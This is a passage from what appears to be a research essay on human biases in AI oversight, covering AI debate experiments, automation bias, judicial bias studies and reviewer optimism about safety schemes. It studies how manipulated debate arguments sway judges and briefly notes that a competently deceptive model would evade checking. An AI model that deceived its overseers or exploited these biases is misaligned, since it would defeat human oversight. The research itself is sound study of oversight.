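| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Every interval includes zero, and the four estimates are too close together to rank.

In the plain debates, 70.8% of participants chose the first speaker, and manipulating the first speaker's arguments did not visibly raise that share. Only second speakers did better when their arguments were manipulated. The manipulations may mainly help a debater who would otherwise be losing. The pattern may also be chance, because only 72 people saw a plain debate and the margin of error on the 70.8% figure is about ten points either way.

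The manipulations did not lower accuracy overall, since they helped the true side as often as the false one. Participants named the culprit just over half the time in both plain and manipulated debates. This is close to chance, even though the clues pointed to one suspect and an opponent had every chance to expose a bad argument. Accuracy would presumably fall if a dishonest debater used these techniques against an honest one who did not.

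The 8.6-point estimate applies to manipulated arguments that had already swayed an AI judge. The researchers tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. Ordinary jargon or padding may therefore have less effect on people. The confidence interval reflects variation between participants but not between stories, and four stories are too few to say much about how the effect would vary across others.

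### Few judges noticed the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also recognised the type of manipulation. Participants recognised length manipulation most often, at 21%, and each of the other types about 8% of the time.

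Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the rest (48% against 63%). But the questions about bias came after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The gap therefore doesn't show that noticing a bias protects people from it. Those who identified the manipulated side were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Participants who said they were already familiar with the type of bias used in their debate chose the manipulated side as often as anyone else.

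One participant's written explanation revealed a bias that none of the manipulations targeted. In a story about a missing briefcase, the participant saw too little evidence against either suspect, chose by instinct and got the verdict wrong. The participant was reserved, identified with the quieter suspect and admitted to "being biased". A check for anchoring, fallacies, jargon and length would have missed this bias, and Liu and colleagues know of it only because the participant volunteered it.

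Participants whose explanations relied on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, reached the right verdict 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. Part of the gap comes from the stories, since the two with the lowest accuracy offered little physical evidence to cite. Participants who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater in 69% of manipulated debates, so attention to evidence did not protect them from the effect of presentation.

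### Does it help to speak first?

Liu and colleagues also report an effect that was not among the four they targeted. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order caused the difference, speaking first moved verdicts by about 11 points, as much as the strongest manipulation did.

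However, the culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The 63% and the 41% therefore come from different pairs of stories, which may differ in difficulty regardless of speaking order. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. Two stories for each order are too few to average out differences between the stories, although Liu and colleagues say that their design avoids this problem by balancing speaking order.

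The website that published the original stories lets readers vote on whether each suspect is guilty or innocent, which provides a partial check on whether some stories were harder than others. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, 82% and 58% of the votes on the culprit were for guilty. In the other two, 66% and 88% were. The second pair was therefore no harder for people who read the full text, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole gap. It still could, because the participants read only the debates, and the AI debaters may have handled the clues better in some stories than in others.

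In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write at the same time and presented the arguments in both orders, because earlier evidence suggested an advantage for the second speaker. This is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. If a company relied on Liu and colleagues' result and gave the second speaker a compensating advantage, it could make a bias worse.

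### Checking a system that is usually right

A debate judge at least hears an objection, but people often have to decide whether to accept an AI system's answer without hearing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The two can reinforce each other if a person starts out trusting the system and then looks mainly for evidence that it is right.

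The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

People can also trust AI systems too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants first gave their own answer and then received advice that sometimes contradicted it. In both groups, people rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Testing only for excessive trust would have missed the more common error.

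Deferring to an AI system can also look like good oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. They suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on the questions that tested factual knowledge. Across 399 attempts, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

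Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model. The transcripts don't prove this, since hard questions might cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the explanation fits the results for another set of questions in the original study, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants could not have known those answers in advance, and conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

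This strategy is a problem because it lets a person beat the model without finding any flaws in its reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. If the person answers what they know and accepts the model's answer to everything else, they will be right on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of the questions, nine percentage points more than the model. The strategy adds nothing once a better model can answer everything the person knows.

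Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that most people could not answer unaided. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a version of GPT-3.5, which got 75% right when asked directly. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the model's. The other half reached 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

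*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, adds a more encouraging result. On questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters most, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

They also examined 72 conversations in which people found the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Both ways of finding the answer depend on the model being inconsistent. A model that was consistently wrong, or that deceived people competently, would give them fewer contradictions to catch.

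### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

In the main experiment, which gave people better conditions, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Surgery replaced medicine as one of the four topics. In one question, they had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry."

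For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was at three points: before any help, after reading an answer from a version of GPT-4, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. The researchers told them that the AI answers were correct most of the time but not always. Of the 48 AI answers, 36 (75%) were correct. Half of the participants also received six research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer.

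Participants with the research questions were 73% accurate, and those without them were 74% accurate. Anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%. If everyone took the full 20 minutes, participants spent about 1,700 hours in total on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

The research did tell people something, because it raised their confidence more when the AI answer was right than when it was wrong. But their confidence rose in both cases. Someone who weighed the evidence well would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. Suppose a person is 75% sure of an AI answer, and research turns up a contradiction for 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, a contradiction should lower the person's confidence to 50%, and the absence of one should raise it to about 86%. For wrong answers, the average is then

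0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 86% ≈ 64%,

which is 11 points lower than before. If research rarely turns up a contradiction even for wrong answers, finding none is weak evidence and confidence should hardly move.

Many participants seem to have treated the AI's answer as strong evidence. One participant, who had become more confident in a wrong answer, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another could not work out a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because AI is usually right. A non-specialist may also read a relevant passage without realising that it contradicts the answer.

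The suggested research questions did not help much with this. Specialists reviewed those suggested for the 12 questions that the AI model had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. A second wave of 39 participants also became more confident in wrong AI answers after their research, even though they could earn $15 for each of 45 correct answers.

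Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other causes. The websites people consulted may have contained the same mistakes as the AI model, which learned from similar text. The experiment also had no randomly assigned group that did the research without first seeing the AI answer, so we don't know how much of the error came from seeing it.

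The longer version describes another group of ten people who worked without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while another two scored 58% and 50%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI answers did harm. But the top two must each have been right on at least six of the 12 questions that the AI model got wrong, so online research could expose many of its errors.

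The AI models in these experiments date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. A current model would make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so people who trusted it would be right more often, but its remaining mistakes might be harder for a non-specialist to find. The experiments do not show whether people would check such a model's answers more or less carefully.

### Judges who already hold strong beliefs

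In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the subject, which far more people have strong feelings about than Lojban. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

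The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. A person's general outlook is not enough to judge such claims correctly. Someone who trusts masks, for instance, may wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Each judge gave a first verdict, talked to AI systems for three rounds and then gave a final verdict. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer unopposed. Researchers call this consultancy and use it as a baseline for debate. The researchers assigned the consultant's side, which was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each type.

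| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both improved by about seven points after debate. Debate beat consultancy by more for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points) because mainstream judges became less accurate in the consultancy sessions. Rahman and colleagues conclude from this difference that debate helped mainstream judges most, but it may also be due to chance, since a direct test of whether the advantage of debate depended on judges' beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13). Carro and colleagues also found that debate improved accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, among people whose prior beliefs they had measured.

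A breakdown of the consultancy sessions shows how far the judges followed a single adviser:

| Judge's first verdict | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge was right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | the right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | the right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | the wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | the wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges switched to the consultant's answer in 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with their first verdict, so they were not simply clinging to their beliefs. A consultant who argued for the wrong answer talked judges out of a correct verdict about half the time. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often provoked resistance, but in their own figures switching is more common. Some confirmation bias may still be present, since judges ended up on the consultant's side more often when it matched their first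 verdict (86%) than when it did not (60%). But people who had some reason for their first verdict would likely show a difference in that direction too, so it does not prove a bias.

The advantage of debate over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. From the table, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of those where it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time, like the AI model in the study by Recchia and colleagues, and the judges had responded in the same way, they would have been right in

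0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

of the sessions, slightly more than after debate. A consultant that is wrong half the time is a good test of whether judges can resist a bad argument. It is a poor guide to whether debate would beat an ordinary AI assistant that gives the answer it considers most likely.

Consultancy also made the judges' confidence ratings less accurate. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. They would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

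Judges were not randomly assigned to debate or consultancy. All 68 did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably better to begin with. Their first verdicts were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, which suggests that selection does not explain all of debate's advantage. But careful people may also learn more from a debate than careless ones.

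### Known answers in place of unknown ones

All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew and the judges did not, as Irving and Askell had proposed. These questions stood in for questions without an answer key. The detective stories came with solutions, specialists had verified the legal, surgical and Lojban answers, and scientific articles settled the claims about COVID-19.

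Liu and colleagues found the 8.6-point shift with an invariance test, which doesn't require an answer key. Recchia and colleagues needed a key for their central result, because without it they could not have known which AI answers were wrong, and rising confidence would have looked like successful checking.

The effects may differ in size when people judge questions about AI safety. A detective story has clues that single out one suspect, and a legal question has an answer that a specialist can find, but a judge who asks whether a safety test will still work on a more capable system may have no decisive clue to find. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to scientific arguments. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% even among their four stories, which were all short mysteries in the same format.

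## Do experts show known biases in their own fields?

Most of the people in these experiments judged subjects outside their own expertise. A company deciding whether a system was safe would ask specialists, and it might hope that years of practice had protected them from common biases. Courts are a good place to test that hope, because courtroom judges weigh arguments for a living and usually nobody can look up whether a verdict was right.

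### Tests of sitting judges

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for five known biases, and all five affected the judges' answers. The tests used short hypothetical cases. For anchoring, framing and hindsight bias, different judges read different versions of the same case.

The anchoring test concerned an electrician who had lost the use of his legs after a truck with faulty brakes hit him. As Guthrie (2007) recounts in *Misjudging*, some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case, which claimed that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. All but two rejected the motion. The judges who had ruled on it then awarded the electrician $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who had not. The $75,000 figure seems to have cut awards by 29%, even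 though nearly all the judges who saw it had decided it was too low.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. The judges read about a prisoner whom a court had penalised for bringing a claim he knew was hopeless. The researchers told each group of judges a different outcome of the prisoner's appeal, then asked all the judges which outcome had been most likely.

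| What the judges learned about the penalty | Judges | Thought "upheld" most likely | Thought "cancelled" most likely | Thought "reduced" most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The appeal court upheld it | 54 | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| The appeal court cancelled it | 54 | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| The appeal court ordered a lighter one | 57 | 40.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |

Across the three groups, the shares who picked the outcome they had just read about added up to 172%. If learning the outcome had made no difference, all three groups would have given roughly the same answers, and the total would have been about 100%. One court's decision is evidence of how such courts decide, so some shift is reasonable, but hardly one this large.

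The researchers also asked the judges whether higher courts overturned their decisions more or less often than those of the other judges in the room. Of the 155 who answered, 87.7% placed themselves in the half overturned less often. Without knowing any judge's actual record, the researchers could establish that at least a third of those who answered were wrong, even if every judge who didn't answer belonged in the half overturned more often.

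The remaining two biases were somewhat weaker in judges than in lay people. One was the inverse fallacy, which is confusing the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. The judges read about a barrel that had fallen from a warehouse hoist and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels negligently once in 1,000 times. Negligently secured barrels broke loose 90% of the time, and safely secured ones 1% of the time. The judges had to say how likely it was that negligence had caused the accident.

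Out of 100,000 barrels, workers would secure 100 negligently, and 90 of these would break loose. They would secure the other 99,900 safely, and 999 of these would break loose. Negligence therefore accounts for 90 of 1,089 accidents, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges correctly chose the range from 0 to 25%, and about as many chose the range above 75%. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) point out in *Blinking on the Bench* that fewer than 20% of doctors solved a nearly identical medical problem. But the judges had an easier task, because they picked one of four ranges, so a guess had a one-in-four chance of being right, whereas the doctors had to supply a number.

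In the framing test, judges advised a party to a $200,000 copyright dispute on whether to settle. The plaintiff had an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $50,000. On average, the plaintiff could expect to gain $50,000 from a trial and the defendant could expect to lose $150,000. Some judges read that the plaintiff had been offered $60,000, and others that the defendant could settle for $140,000. Both offers were $10,000 better than the expected result of a trial, but judges were more inclined to recommend settlement to the plaintiff, who stood to gain money, than to the defendant, who stood to lose it.

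### How much does expertise help?

The smaller framing effect is weak evidence that expertise protects against framing, because the lay people had answered similar problems in other studies. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains Losses and Judges*, later found a large framing effect in judges. They asked 40 California trial judges whether a company had paid a consultant the "fair salary" that a contract promised. In one version, the company cut the salary by 7% when there was no inflation. In the other, it raised the salary by 5% when inflation was 12%. The consultant lost about 7% in purchasing power either way. Nine of the 20 judges who read about the cut ruled for the consultant, and none of the 20 who read about the raise did. The researchers acknowledge that some judges may have been thinking of the low national inflation rate instead of the local rate in the case, but they consider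 this explanation unlikely.

In an experiment that Guthrie describes, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos compared judges and jurors on the same case. A man had poured petrol on smouldering leaves and blamed the maker of the can for his burns. Some participants also learned that the maker had later sent customers a warning and recall letter, which a court had ruled inadmissible. None of the judges unaware of the letter held the maker liable, but 25% of those who knew about it did. Among jurors, the share rose from 8.8% to 27.3%. Legal training evidently made it no easier to disregard the letter.

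In another experiment, judges decided whether a film studio had promised a consultant a producer's credit. Of those who read only the basic facts, 55.6% ruled for the consultant. Others also heard a recording in which the consultant admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Two-thirds of these judges ruled the conversation confidential and therefore inadmissible, but only 29.2% of those who excluded it ruled for the consultant. The comparison is not fully random, because it leaves out the judges who admitted the recording. However, judges who exclude evidence that harms the consultant are probably, if anything, more sympathetic to him, so the true effect may be larger.

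The recording was good evidence of what happened, and a judge who took it into account was probably closer to the truth. Judges are required to ignore such evidence for other reasons, such as so that people can speak freely to their lawyers. The experiment therefore shows that judges find it hard to disregard information, not that they weigh it badly. A company that tells its reviewers to ignore who wrote a safety analysis relies on the same ability, and it would do better to remove the author's name.

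Irrelevant information can affect judges' decisions. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, report that a street address influenced the numerical judgements of 563 judges. *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives figures for 526 judges. The judges had to fine a music venue, named after its street address, for late-night noise. Half read that it was called Roadhouse 58, and half that it was called Roadhouse 11,866. The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866, and seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866. The address was no reason for a higher fine, though the evidence for the difference is not overwhelming (p = 0.04).

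Judges did resist hindsight bias in one experiment. They read about a police officer who thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the boot. Others read that the officer had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon, and they decided whether to admit this evidence. Both decisions depended on whether the officer had good enough grounds for a search. Of the judges deciding on the warrant, 23.9% thought he did, compared with 27.7% of those who knew what the search had found, a difference well within chance. The same research group found that judges could also disregard inadmissible confessions.

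Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules on searches prompt judges to reason step by step instead of trusting their intuition. They also note that the search case asked for a legal ruling, whereas the prisoner's case asked for a prediction. Both explanations are guesses made after the results were known. If the explanation about rules is right, expertise protects people best from bias in fields with detailed procedures, and AI safety has few such procedures.

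*Blinking on the Bench* also reports how 252 Florida judges did on a three-question reasoning test. One question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is five cents, but 69.4% of the judges gave the obvious answer, ten cents. On average, the judges got 1.23 of the three questions right, about the same as students at the University of Michigan, and their scores had no significant relationship with their years of experience.

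The researchers think trial judges learn little from experience because they seldom find out when they are wrong. A chess player who makes a bad move loses the game, but a trial judge may not learn of a mistake for years, and only if someone appeals. Even then, appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions. People who judge the safety of AI systems also seldom find out when they are wrong.

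All these experiments used brief written cases, which most of the judges read at training conferences, with nothing at stake. In a real trial, lawyers can point out that a number is irrelevant, and a judge who takes more time might disregard it. The experiments show that expertise does not remove these biases, but they do not show how large the biases are in court.

### Hungry judges or sorted cases?

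Records of real rulings avoid this problem but create another, as a famous claim about hungry judges illustrates. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers concluded that judges tire of making decisions and then tend to refuse requests because refusing is easier.

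This does not follow, because the parole boards did not hear the cases in random order. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that they tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. If every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one did not, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15% even if the judges never tired.

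That fall is much smaller than the one in the data, and Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers. But Andreas Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, identified another possible cause. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last few minutes with short ones, which are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this habit alone could produce part of the decline.

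Hunger or fatigue may still have had some effect, but these records cannot show how much. An AI company that searched its own review records for bias could make the same mistake. If its reviewers rejected more safety analyses late in the day, they might be tired, or they might be leaving the most doubtful analyses until last. The company could find out which by assigning the analyses to time slots at random.

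### AI researchers prefer longer reviews

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) also tested for bias among people who evaluate AI research, using a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Before a conference accepts a paper, other researchers review its strengths and weaknesses. Goldberg and colleagues made much longer versions of some of these reviews by adding text with no useful information, then asked researchers to rate the quality of either the original or the longer version on a seven-point scale.

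The originals scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29. This is better evidence of a bias towards length than Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, in which the longer arguments also contained an extra reason. It also shows the bias in specialists doing a familiar task. A review of a paper has no answer key, so the raters had to decide for themselves whether it was thorough and fair.

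The 0.56-point difference is modest, and the experiment tested ratings of reviews, not of research. Two people evaluating the same review also disagreed about 30% of the time, roughly as often as NeurIPS reviewers disagree about papers. Averaging over more raters would make the scores more consistent, but would not remove the preference for longer reviews.

### Developers misjudged their own speed

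METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a large error in experts' judgements about AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on the software projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

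Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After months of working both with and without it, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Personal involvement can't be the whole explanation. METR also asked economics and machine learning experts who had not done any of the tasks, and they predicted larger time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers may have started with an expectation that many experts shared, and their experience may have been too ambiguous to correct it. No developer did the same task twice, so none could directly compare the times.

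The slowdown is probably out of date. In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Both kinds of selection probably make AI look less useful than it is. The update changes the estimate of how useful the tools are, but the developers in the first trial still misjudged their own experience.

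Safety assessments can rely on similar judgements. Bowkis and colleagues note that a company may base part of its overall assessment on surveys of its research staff, and they cite a survey in Anthropic's published safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff know a great deal about how a model behaves in daily use, but the developers in METR's study also knew their projects very well and were still wrong about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

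### Is AI research less prone to emotional bias?

Buhl and colleagues suggest in their safety case sketch that moral and emotional biases matter less in AI research. This is plausible for tasks such as choosing a caching rule for a piece of software, which few people have strong feelings about. Guthrie and colleagues' study of specialist bankruptcy judges offers some support, since the judges were susceptible to anchoring and framing but seemed unaffected by some emotional factors. If people who judge AI research are similar, a company should concentrate its bias checks on cognitive biases.

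However, it is hard to guess which subjects will engage people's values. Guthrie describes an analysis of 45,826 opinions by federal trial judges between 1933 and 1987. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents reached liberal decisions in 57% of race discrimination cases, compared with 42% for judges appointed by Republicans. In rent control cases, which are also politically charged, the figures were 61% and 59%. The two groups of judges heard different cases, which may account for some of the gap in race discrimination decisions or hide a larger political effect in rent control decisions. But someone predicting the gaps from the subject alone would probably have expected a larger one for rent control.

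AI researchers also have personal interests in the work they judge. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their own papers, even after adjusting for the length and quality of the reviews. This part of the study was not randomised, so favourable reviews may have been better in ways the adjustment missed. Still, the result suggests that working in a technical field does not by itself make people impartial.

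Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to supervise automated safety research, but Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, has observed that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Someone with no strong feelings about caching or any other technical detail may still be optimistic because they have spent years on a scheme, work for a company that can't release its next model without one, or want the problem to have a solution. The sketch's suggestion could therefore be right about most individual research tasks but wrong about the final question of whether the system is safe.

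Optimism might also be a purely cognitive error, like the expectation shared by METR's developers and outside experts. For a safety argument, the direction of the error matters more than its cause, because if reviewers share a hope that a scheme works, most of their mistakes will favour release. Some safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because they build their reputations by finding flaws. A panel that included them might be less one-sided, though we can't assume that the two biases would cancel out.

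Bowkis and colleagues explain why the field might be slow to correct such an error. Researchers who try to make a model more capable can usually measure the result, so a mistaken idea soon fails a test. Safety researchers have only indirect measurements. Repeated testing has corrected many errors in physics, but it has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that, at any given time, safety researchers might be unable to tell whether most published safety research is right or wrong.

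This argument is based on the nature of the work and the history of science, not on measurements of bias in safety researchers. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) likewise describe how known biases could affect AI developers and safety researchers. For instance, a team might prepare only for the harms that come to mind most easily, or judge a project's prospects without asking how often similar projects succeed. They propose experiments to test whether such biases occur in this setting.

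Optimism about safety schemes would be fairly easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects with known results to measure how well AI agents handle questions that are hard to judge. Experimenters could use the same kind of material to test safety researchers, showing them the designs of finished experiments whose results they had not seen and asking how likely each method was to have worked. If methods that received an average estimate of 70% had worked only half the time, the researchers would have been too optimistic. To find out whether they were especially optimistic about safety, the experimenters could describe the same method to some of them as a way to make models safer and to others as a way to make models more capable.

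## Why do judges and researchers miss biases?

People often fail to notice their own biases, even ones that psychologists described decades ago. Safety researchers may therefore be unable to say whether they are too optimistic, although asking them would be much easier than running an experiment on them. Psychologists have also overlooked biases, and have sometimes diagnosed a bias on faulty evidence.

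### Do people know what swayed them?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often cannot say what influenced their judgements. In one of the studies it reports, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

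In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various things, such as a detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name the brand Tide. Across eight such tests, memorising the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports did not match the real effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number who had probably been influenced.

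A student who denied the influence may have been right. If a cue raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway. The experiment shows that the cue affected the group, but not which students it affected. For the same reason, a bias check can't settle whether an individual judge's denial is correct.

People also report influences that did not occur. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but it had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. In an anchoring study with 60 students, participants in every condition said they had relied moderately on the anchor, whether it had influenced their estimates strongly or had not influenced them at all.

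Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by reporting what would plausibly cause it, because they do not observe how they reached it. A loud noise seems a plausible reason to dislike a film, but a position on a table seems a silly reason to prefer a pair of stockings. If they are right, judges will be worst at reporting the influences that seem most absurd, such as the street address that affected judges' fines.

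The researchers had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, so their studies probably exaggerate how often this happens. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied that the position of the clothes affected them to avoid looking foolish. But the researchers' own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and people were influenced by many things they had expected not to matter. They discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

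Recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, gave 727 people tasks that induced 11 well-known biases, then asked whether and how each bias had influenced them. The correlations between reported and actual influence were between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly aware. Correlations of that size mean the reports accounted for only about 9% to 20% of the variation in actual influence. Some of the rest may be measurement error, because it is hard to measure how much a bias affected one person.

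Three of the same researchers found much greater accuracy for ordinary choices. In Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they weren't merely inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

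Morris and colleagues criticise earlier work on such choices for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes in the same way. Only 40% of their participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts. An experimenter who makes that assumption may mistake a participant's accurate report for an inaccurate one.

These findings may be compatible with those of Nisbett and Wilson. People choosing a home know that size is relevant and may deliberately think about it, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think about position. A judge of an AI safety debate might therefore know that the experimental results influenced their decision more than the theory did, but not know whether the order of the speakers affected it.

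### The bias blind spot

People who know about a bias tend to think that it mainly affects others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (*The Bias Blind Spot*, 2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, calling them "effects" or "tendencies". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Another 30 students rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller but still clear gap.

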